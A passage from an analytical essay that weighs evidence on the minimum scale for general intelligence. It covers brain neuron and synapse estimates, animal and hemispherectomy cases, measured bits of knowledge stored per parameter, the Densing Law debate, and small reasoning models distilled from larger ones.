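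For n = 1,000, that threshold is 40,000 bits, although the secret is only 1,000 bits long. In this case, discovering the secret provably takes more memory than using it, unless the learner has an enormous supply of data. But 40,000 bits is only 5 kilobytes, so the result doesn't show that discovering general intelligence requires a data centre.

The table below compares four systems by the resources they use. A lookup table such as Block's replaces nearly all computation with storage, while universal search stores almost nothing but computes for an impossibly long time. A trained network falls between these extremes. Its developers use a lot of compute and data once, during training, to produce a network of moderate size and speed.

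| System | Description length | Running time | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for an hour of conversation | At least 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, on Block's figures | One lookup per reply | Every reply, in advance |
| Universal search | Very short: enough code to list, run and check programs | Up to 10³⁰¹ times as long as the right program, if that program has 1,000 bits | The problem and a way to check answers |
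| Trained network (dense, 3 billion parameters) | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits | 6 billion operations per token | 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example |
| Human brain | Unknown, with roughly 10¹⁴ synapses | Fast enough for everyday life | Years of experience, but far fewer words than a language model |

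## What brains show about the minimum scale

The human brain is the one system in this comparison whose general capability nobody disputes, so its size is the obvious evidence about how small a general intelligence could be. Suppose a brain uses an amount b of some resource. Then at least one generally capable system exists at that scale, and:

minimum scale for any possible method ≤ b

This rules out every necessity claim that sets the threshold for that resource at b or higher, but not claims that set it lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to planning a bridge when the only other bridge you know of is made of 100,000 bricks. You can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know how many fewer would do.

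Brains could also tell us about the lower limit if evolution had made them nearly as efficient as possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to be true of at least some tasks, and that those tasks would use most of the brain's resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate the idea. Without that assumption, the brain provides only an upper limit on what the best possible method needs, and transformers may need more.

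### Neurons, operations and words

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so small a sample the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on five elderly women, and its results imply an average of 61 to 73 billion. There is no clear explanation for the difference. One woman with no cognitive impairment had 62 billion neurons. If that count is right, it lowers the upper limit on how many neurons general intelligence requires, because one capable person is enough to set that limit.

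About 16 billion of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, individual counts in three studies ranged from 7 to 32 billion and differed at least twofold within each study. Some of that variation is probably measurement error.

Neurons communicate through junctions called synapses, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them and by the arithmetic needed to imitate the effect of each spike:

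10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%. One reason is that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase fewer than 10²² bits a second.

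Much higher estimates are mostly of the computing needed to simulate the brain's biology. One set runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for a simulation of individual molecules. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, uses the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz, to illustrate how much more computing an exact simulation can take. A programmer reproducing the console exactly needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times as fast. Programs that played the games well enough, without reproducing the console exactly, had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

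Over 20 years, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is close to the 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train the dense 3-billion-parameter model described earlier on 20 trillion tokens. Carlsmith's full range gives 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵, all below the training compute of the largest models. So a learner probably doesn't need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to become generally capable, unless we also count what evolution did beforehand.

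The difference in text is much larger. Estimates from home recordings suggest that American children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 90 million by age 13. Researchers who train models on child-sized data often use a round 100 million words. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 150,000 times as much.

Children also see, hear and touch things, and LeCun calculated that the amount of visual data a four-year-old has taken in is comparable to the data used in a large training run. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern replies that most of this input is repetitive and predictable, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This is a good argument that people don't need that much visual data to become intelligent, though people without one sense still learn a great deal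 from the others.

### Why a synapse is not a parameter

Neuroscientists often summarize a synapse by its weight, the expected effect of one spike on the receiving neuron. This resembles a parameter, which sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. But a synapse also changes with recent activity on several timescales, so some researchers think imitating one would take many parameters. On the other hand, the brain may use many synapses for something an artificial network stores once. An image-recognition network can use the same few parameters to detect edges in every part of a picture. The visual cortex can't reuse parameters this way, and Byrnes thinks each small patch has to learn edge detection separately.

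The comparison with a small model therefore depends heavily on whether the conversion rule counts each synapse as a parameter or compares the amount of information stored.

| What is compared | Human brain | Dense 3-billion-parameter model | Brain relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synapse = one parameter | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 33,000 to 330,000 times as large |
| Stored information, on Byrnes's estimates | At most 10 to 100 GB | 6 GB | At most 2 to 17 times as large |

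No existing model is close to the size of a brain under the first rule, but under the second, the brain's contents would fit in 5 to 50 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the brain might count as a small model.

Byrnes based the 10 GB figure on GPT-3, which would fit into about 100 GB when compressed. He guessed that GPT-3 knows a hundred times as much as any person of the kind of material language models store, such as grammar and general knowledge, so a person's share would take up 1 GB. He also assumed that this material fills at least a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB.

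He later raised the limit to 100 GB because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take up around 3 GB as compressed text, which is uncomfortably close to the original limit given that it covers only one kind of memory.

One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the argument is circular, since we don't know how much a system must store to match a person. Spare capacity might also help with learning, even if the finished memories are compact. Byrnes answered that counting synapses probably overstates even the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses, because the brain stores information and calculates in the same place. If he is right, 10¹⁴ synapses are equivalent to 100 billion to a trillion parameters, the size of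 today's large models. None of these conversions is reliable enough to establish a minimum number of parameters.

### The genome and evolution's search

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is about an eighth of the size of the 3-billion-parameter model's file, and the genome contains the instructions for the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.

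The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list giving only the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must instead contain general rules for growing a brain. A complete list would easily fit in the genome of a worm such as *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections.

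The human genome holds about 800 megabytes of information, which puts an upper limit on how long the initial description of a generally capable learner has to be, not counting the cell that reads the genome and the body that grows from it. An adult also needs a large brain and everything they have learned. The claim that the starting program must be longer than about 800 megabytes is therefore false, but the finished system may still have to be much larger.

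The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution supplies much of the structure that AI researchers expect a network to learn from data. Many animals behave competently so soon after birth that they can't have learned much. A foal walks within hours, and a young spider can hunt. Because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, evolution had to produce compact wiring rules, which may also work well in new situations. If Zador is right, comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions of tokens is misleading, because the child starts with the results of evolution.

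One reply is that the human genome mostly encodes a good learner. Human babies are far less capable than foals, and Gwern points out that they take more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. People also learn to read, program and prove theorems, which evolution can't have specifically prepared them to do. Byrnes accepts that some inherited complexity matters, but thinks a small team of programmers could work out the necessary architecture and settings by trial and error. Zador's argument is strongest for movement and perception, while general capability depends at least as much on tasks that people have to learn. But the inherited structure could also be what makes people learn so efficiently, in which case both sides are partly right.

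A different reply is that evolution's search was enormous. In a 2020 forecasting report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If this counts as part of our training, the brain shows that a modest scale is enough to run a general intelligence, but discovering one may have taken a huge amount of computation. Even so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is only another upper limit on the computation needed. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not intelligence. Researchers can experiment deliberately and study brains as working examples, so they may need far less.

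### Animal brains

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the work behind the 86 billion figure, argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has about the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons, and a typical balance between the cortex and the rest. It stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans.

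These studies counted cells rather than testing abilities. They make it less likely that human intelligence depends on a radically new kind of brain, and they fit the idea that adding neurons to a primate brain makes it more capable. But people also differ from other apes because they have language, a longer childhood and a culture that preserves what earlier generations learned. A threefold difference in neuron number between a few species can't separate these causes. Goriely also warns that researchers have based scaling rules on poorly established counts.

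The elephant shows that total neuron count is a poor measure on its own. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, leaving only 6 billion elsewhere. A claim that general intelligence requires a certain number of neurons would have to specify which neurons, and preferably why those matter.

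Birds manage with much less brain tissue, which makes brain mass an especially bad measure of scale. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, and 1.9 billion in a blue-and-yellow macaw's. A macaque monkey has 1.7 billion in its cortex, but its whole brain weighs about four times as much as the macaw's and six times the raven's.

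Corvids and parrots also show a fairly broad range of abilities. Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests developed for apes, covering quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. By four months old, the ravens scored about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them. In another experiment, Goffin's cockatoos learned to open a box with five different locks in sequence, and adjusted when researchers removed or reordered the locks. These abilities are more general than a single instinct, but no bird can do or learn most of the cognitive tasks that people can. The results therefore lower the estimate of the scale needed for flexible problem solving, but not the upper limit on the scale needed for general capability.

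Insects and spiders provide weaker evidence. Byrnes puts a honeybee's brain at very roughly a million neurons and a billion synapses. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter whichever arm of a maze displayed the colour they had just seen. The bees then applied the rule to patterns, and another group, trained on smells, applied it to colours. The bees had learned an abstract relation, but it was only one relation and it took considerable training.

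*Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, probably have even fewer neurons than bees. In laboratory tests, they looked at prey from a perch and usually chose the route that led to it, even when they had to go down and lose sight of the prey. This is impressive planning for a very small brain, but the task was hunting, which *Portia* evolved to do.

Gwern also mentions that dragonflies home in on their prey using 16 neurons. Those neurons transmit the direction of the prey to the wings, but many more have to work out that direction from what the eyes see, so 16 understates the number of neurons the task requires.

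Byrnes quotes Christiano's observation that excellent chess takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". A network with under 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a bee has a billion synapses. But like Deep Blue, such a network has one narrow skill, so it doesn't show that general capability is possible at a smaller scale.

### People with missing or compressed brain tissue

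Animals studied usually have a known number of neurons but limited abilities. Some people with damaged brains are generally capable, so their cases could directly lower the upper limit on the minimum scale needed for general intelligence, provided we know how much working brain they have.

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in childhood. A 2004 study from Johns Hopkins followed 71 children. Of the 53 whose IQ the researchers could compare before and after surgery, 34 changed by less than 15 points. Many had low scores before surgery because of the disease that caused their epilepsy. But some patients reach normal IQs, hold jobs and live independently. IQ tests cover a fairly broad range of abilities, so a normal score together with an ordinary adult life is good evidence of general capability.

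Hemispherectomy patients show that one hemisphere can be enough for general intelligence, at least when the other is lost early. The usual description, "half a brain", is misleading because the cerebellum, which contains most human neurons, stays in place. Losing half of the 16 billion cortical neurons therefore leaves about 90% of the brain's total. These cases lower the upper limit on how many cortical neurons general intelligence requires by about a factor of two, but a brain is at least 33,000 times larger than a small model if each synapse counts as one parameter.

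The claims about hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue against the skull, are more dramatic and much less certain. The British paediatrician John Lorber described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who, he said, had "virtually no brain". A 1980 article in *Science* made the case famous. Lorber relied on an early scan that seemed to show a very thin cortex. He had not counted neurons, and critics replied that the scan couldn't distinguish missing tissue from compressed tissue.

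In 2007, French doctors published clearer images of the brain of a 44-year-old civil servant, which had greatly enlarged fluid-filled spaces. He had a family and an IQ of 75. The doctors measured the shape of his brain but not its neurons or synapses. Both men had fairly general abilities, but nobody knows how much working brain tissue they had, so neither case lowers the minimum scale by a known amount.

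### Modest hardware or spare capacity

In 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could match the mathematician John von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed. His estimate assumed that researchers already knew how to build such a system and had spent three years improving it.

The estimate uses the lower part of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes assumes that at most 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second and counts one operation for each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit, because a programmer who understood the algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons, perhaps reducing the computation by a factor of 100. Electricity wouldn't be an obstacle either, since a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost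 about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The argument is weaker on memory. The card can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could read 10 GB of memories a hundred times a second. At the revised limit of 100 GB, it could read them only ten times a second, and they wouldn't fit in the card's 24 GB. Byrnes kept the 75% estimate because he had allowed for some error and because people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment.

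A commenter also objected that a program representing all 10¹⁴ synapses would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which would take a hundred of these cards. Byrnes answered that a good program needn't copy the brain synapse by synapse. That is plausible, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, and his main stated reason for doubt is that researchers may never find it.

Gwern proposes that people generalize so well because their brains are so large. A network is overparameterized if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Such a network can still learn to handle new examples rather than just memorizing the ones it was trained on. In experiments on a phenomenon called grokking, a small network first learns its arithmetic examples perfectly but fails almost every new problem. If training continues long enough, with a penalty for large parameters,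 the network sometimes starts to solve the new problems too, because it has found a simpler method that works for all of them.

On Gwern's account, brains learn in a similar way. Their many connections let them move smoothly from one way of understanding the world to another, and they make large changes as they learn, which disrupts memories but leads to better general rules. This would explain why people forget so much and still generalize well. Gwern sees savants as a partial exception. Kim Peek, for example, remembered thousands of books but couldn't explain many common proverbs.

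To test the idea, Gwern suggests training a model of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million very diverse words. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters, would repeatedly rise and fall. By the formula used earlier, one pass through the text would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of the training compute for the 3-billion-parameter model. But the method would probably need many passes, and the model would take up 200 terabytes. Gwern calls the proposal "unlikely" and recommends trying it first on arithmetic and small images.

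The two views are less opposed than they seem. Gwern expects that developers could shrink the model considerably once it had found the right general rules, so its large size would be part of the scale to discover rather than the scale to run. In a later note, Byrnes similarly compares spare capacity to a scratchpad, where a learner keeps track of many possible explanations until the evidence favours one. Developers could remove this spare capacity after training.

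The remaining disagreement is about systems that keep learning. A model that loses its spare connections might also lose some of its ability to learn new tasks. Byrnes guesses that the scratchpad matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, so a compact store of settled beliefs could handle the rest. Researchers could compress a capable model and test whether it still learns unfamiliar tasks as quickly as the original.

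## How much of a model's size is stored knowledge

Brains show that general capability is possible at a certain scale, but we can't infer from them how many parameters a transformer needs. In current deep learning, whether scale is necessary depends on what the parameters do. If most of them store facts, a small model may lack little except knowledge, which it could look up. If reasoning itself takes hundreds of billions of parameters, a small model could not make up for its size by looking up facts.

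### The loss that more text can't remove

The scaling law is one reason to think that size matters, because no amount of text can bring the loss of a model with N parameters below E + A/Nᵃ. In the original 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, E is 1.69, A is 406.4 and the exponent a is 0.34, which gives these floors:

3 billion parameters: 1.69 + 406.4 / (3 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 1.69 + 0.24 = 1.93

1 trillion parameters: 1.69 + 406.4 / (10¹²)^0.34 = 1.69 + 0.03 = 1.72

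With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the floors rise to 2.06 and 1.85, but the gap is still 0.21. On those values, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens has a loss of 2.09, so unlimited more text would lower it by only 0.03. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach 2.06 after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

A gap of 0.21 is about 0.3 bits per token. A university's founding year carries about 9 bits, so the small model falls short by roughly one founding year every 30 tokens. The formula doesn't show what the missing information consists of. It could be mostly obscure names and dates, or patterns that a reader would need careful reasoning to spot. A model that lacked only the names and dates would be much closer to general capability than one that missed the patterns.

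The floor is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Its constants describe transformers from 2022 and the text they trained on. For a different collection of web text, the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* implies floors of about 2.11 and 1.90. The gap is again about 0.21, but this fit also relies on data from Hoffmann and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. The floor also assumes unlimited text, which is an extreme extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to low-compute training runs and used it to predict the losses of runs that used more compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

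Better data could change the floor because E and A depend on what the model has to predict. A network that isn't trained on garbled web pages can use its parameters for something else, although its loss on cleaner text isn't directly comparable. The effect of distillation is harder to predict. In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, A/Nᵃ is the gap between a perfect predictor and the best possible transformer of a given size, so no teacher could help a student of that size reduce it. But they estimated the gap from networks trained in the ordinary way, which may be well short of the best. If so, a student trained on a teacher's answers might get below the fitted floor.

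### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers can measure storage more directly by training networks on made-up information, because they then know exactly how much there is to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A birth date had 67,200 possibilities, so it carries 16 bits, and a full record carries about 48. They turned the records into short biographies, trained networks on them, and calculated the fewest bits a network must have stored to reproduce the details as accurately as it did. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for networks of many sizes and shapes.

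The networks stored 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even with 100 exposures to each. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Compressing the finished network to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce the knowledge it stored, but compressing it to 4 bits cut that knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

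Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the next token, so a network can do better than chance only by memorizing. They measured how many bits a trained network saved in describing its training strings. As they added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

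The difference between these results may come partly from the tasks. To use a biography, a network has to connect a name with a date however the sentence is worded, while a random string always appears in the same form. The result also varies with the network's design. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment on another family of small transformers, and describes this as the storage achieved rather than an upper limit. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

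For the 3-billion-parameter model, the measurements imply the following capacities:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 1.35 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 750 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 375 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 300 MB |
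| Allen-Zhu and Li, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 260 MB |

The first row extrapolates a long way, because the largest network in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had only 6.9 million parameters. All of the rows also assume that a model can use its full capacity to store knowledge, but a real model needs some of it for grammar and reasoning.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model could store the records of about 125 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. Byrnes guessed that one person has 1 GB (8 billion bits) of this kind of knowledge, so even the 3-billion-parameter model could store most of it.

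A model with about 3 billion parameters can store about 6 × 10⁹ bits at 2 bits per parameter, which is far too little to hold its training text. A loss of 2.09 nats per token is about 3 bits, so 20 trillion tokens contain about 6 × 10¹³ bits that the model can't predict, or 10,000 times what it can store. A small model therefore has to lose almost all the details in its training text, and it will mostly keep those that appear often.

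### The Densing Law and obscure facts

Small models have nevertheless improved very quickly. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this by comparing each model with a family of reference models they trained. They estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, then divided by that model's actual parameter count. They call this ratio capability density. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

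Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. A later estimate of the doubling time is 3.5 months, which is an elevenfold increase each year. If that continued for every ability, a 3-billion-parameter model would match today's trillion-parameter models in about two and a half years.

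The amount of knowledge stored per parameter can't keep growing at the Densing Law's pace for long. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so a network that already stores 2 bits per parameter could double its storage at most three times. At that pace, this would take less than a year.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether models have come to store more facts for their size. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's research area and one example of their work. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For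 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token, as expected if the facts are spread over all the experts.

Li then used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to separate the effect of size from the effect of release date:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

In this fit, doubling the parameters was associated with a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained 1.3 points a month, or about 15 a year. They gained 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true trend may be zero. In the same kind of comparison, models of a fixed size gained 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they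 gained 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores.

Li admitted that an AI agent had produced the first version of the study, including its code and questions, in about four days. Two researchers, writing as Sturb and LawrenceC, reran it in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the code's scoring method differed from the one described in the paper. When they fixed both problems, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from around 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised range for the same model is 1.5 to 15 trillion, so the benchmark is a poor way to estimate the size of a model when its developer keeps that secret.

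The flat trend over time held in all the checks, including comparisons within the same developer and the same model family. Refusals probably don't explain it. Newer models decline to answer more often, and the revised scoring counts this as not knowing, which could hide some progress. But the first version also showed a flat trend, and it penalized wrong answers, which favours models that decline.

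Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts, which seems right, since four of its five benchmarks test mathematics, programming or logical reasoning. The two studies are compatible if models now need fewer parameters than before to reason, but not to recall facts.

### Why procedures compress

Li's explanation is that one procedure can handle an unlimited number of cases, while each arbitrary fact has to be stored separately. There are 10²⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, but a short program can add any of them. A better training method can help a network find such a program or a shorter one, but no method lets a network derive from general principles that a particular bridge opened in 1931. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, and storing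 a million unrelated years takes about 9 million bits, no matter how capable the model is. In the terms used earlier, a list of arbitrary facts has a Kolmogorov complexity close to its length.

This explains why factual storage has a limit, but models may not have reached it. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubts that developers gain much by training on very obscure facts, and developers may have put their effort into reasoning instead. The junk-text experiments suggest that some models store far fewer useful facts than they could. A developer who marked reliable sources and repeated rare facts more often might raise a small model's score without adding parameters. The flat trend is therefore good evidence of how developers have trained models so far, but weaker evidence that a model of a given size can't know more.

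Looped language models pass each token through the same layers several times, while an ordinary transformer passes it through once. Looping adds computation without adding parameters in which to store knowledge. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, these matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

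Zhu and colleagues then ran controlled experiments in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's. Looping did not increase how much knowledge a network stored, which was about 2 bits per parameter with or without it, but it made networks much better at tasks that required combining several facts. The looped models save memory but not computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as many operations as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs.

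### Rare cases

In a 2020 paper, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that good accuracy can require memorization, even for a learner that is excellent at finding general rules. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, and the learner may see only one example of a rare kind. It can't tell whether that example is a mistake or a genuine case that will come up again. If it ignores every such example, it avoids memorizing mistakes but gets the genuine rare cases wrong when they reappear.

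Ignoring rare kinds of examples can greatly reduce accuracy because there are so many of these kinds. Suppose a learner has a million training examples, and 100,000 of them are the only ones of their kind. If each of those kinds makes up one in a million future cases, together they make up a tenth of all future cases. A learner that ignored them could lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

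Feldman's argument applies only where the answer to a rare example can't be worked out from common ones. An unusual sum follows the same rules as any other, so a model that can add doesn't need to memorize it. But a doctor can't work out the name of a rare disease from the names of common ones. Much skilled work includes such cases, which is a serious problem for a small model that has to answer from its parameters alone. The argument doesn't require the memory to be in the parameters, though, and some designs keep it in an outside store that the model can consult, much as doctors look things up.

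### How far knowledge and reasoning come apart

If facts take up space and procedures can be compressed, size should affect scores on knowledge tests more than scores on reasoning tests. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 16 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks. Within a family, knowledge scores rose fairly reliably with the number of parameters, while reasoning scores rose less steadily and often by less at the larger sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, scored far higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 of the 16 and had no clear overall effect on knowledge scores.

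These comparisons can't show that size caused the differences, because the models also differed in their training. Most benchmarks also require some of both abilities. A science question, for example, may require the model to recall a formula and then apply it.

Recall also involves more than storage. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions with written reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning helped, even though the questions had no steps to work through. With up to 100 attempts per question, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced without reasoning. On one test, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once.

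Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When the researchers gave it a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, it kept most of the improvement over many attempts. However, a false fact in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

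It is therefore too simple to divide parameters into some for facts and others for reasoning, and a low score on a factual test may partly reflect a failure to retrieve facts the model has stored. But reasoning can only bring out what the parameters already contain or imply. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, turning reasoning on raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions.

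None of this supports the claim that a generally capable transformer needs more than 10 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, 10 billion parameters can hold 2.5 GB of knowledge, two and a half times Byrnes's guess for one person. A small model can't match a large one's knowledge of obscure facts, but people don't have that knowledge either. The storage measurements don't show how many parameters reasoning takes. Small models trained mainly to reason, such as VibeThinker-3B, test that more directly.

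## Small models distilled from large ones

At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can store most of what Byrnes guesses one person knows. To test whether small models can also reason like a capable person, developers have distilled them from much larger ones. A generally capable small model would show that scale is not necessary to run a general intelligence. Nobody has built one yet, but some small models now solve problems that the largest models could not solve two years ago.

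### From Phi to the DeepSeek-R1 students

Microsoft's Phi series was an early success. Phi-1, from June 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote short Python programs. Its developers trained it on code they selected for its teaching value, and on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for the purpose. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Its developers listed GPT-3.5's score as 47%.

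Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, learned partly from GPT-4o. It outscored GPT-4o by 56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 3.0% to GPT-4o's 39.4%. A distilled model can therefore do better at reasoning than the model it learned from, even if it recalls far fewer facts.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI used the same approach to teach long written reasoning. Its 671-billion-parameter model, R1, produced most of a set of about 800,000 worked answers. The company trained six existing open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on this set. It then tested them on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 questions a year. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 28.9% right, the 7-billion one 55.5% and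 the 32-billion one 72.6%. R1 scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained to reason at length, scored 9.3%.

Many groups then reported improving the smallest student with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several of these models under identical conditions and found that the gains were no larger than the original student's variation from run to run. They also ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that affects which tokens a model picks. Scores on the smaller tests typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points, so a single run is weak evidence of which of two models is better.

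### How VibeThinker-3B learned

The strongest evidence against the need for size comes from VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that they made it by further training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model that had already learned from a large amount of text and code.

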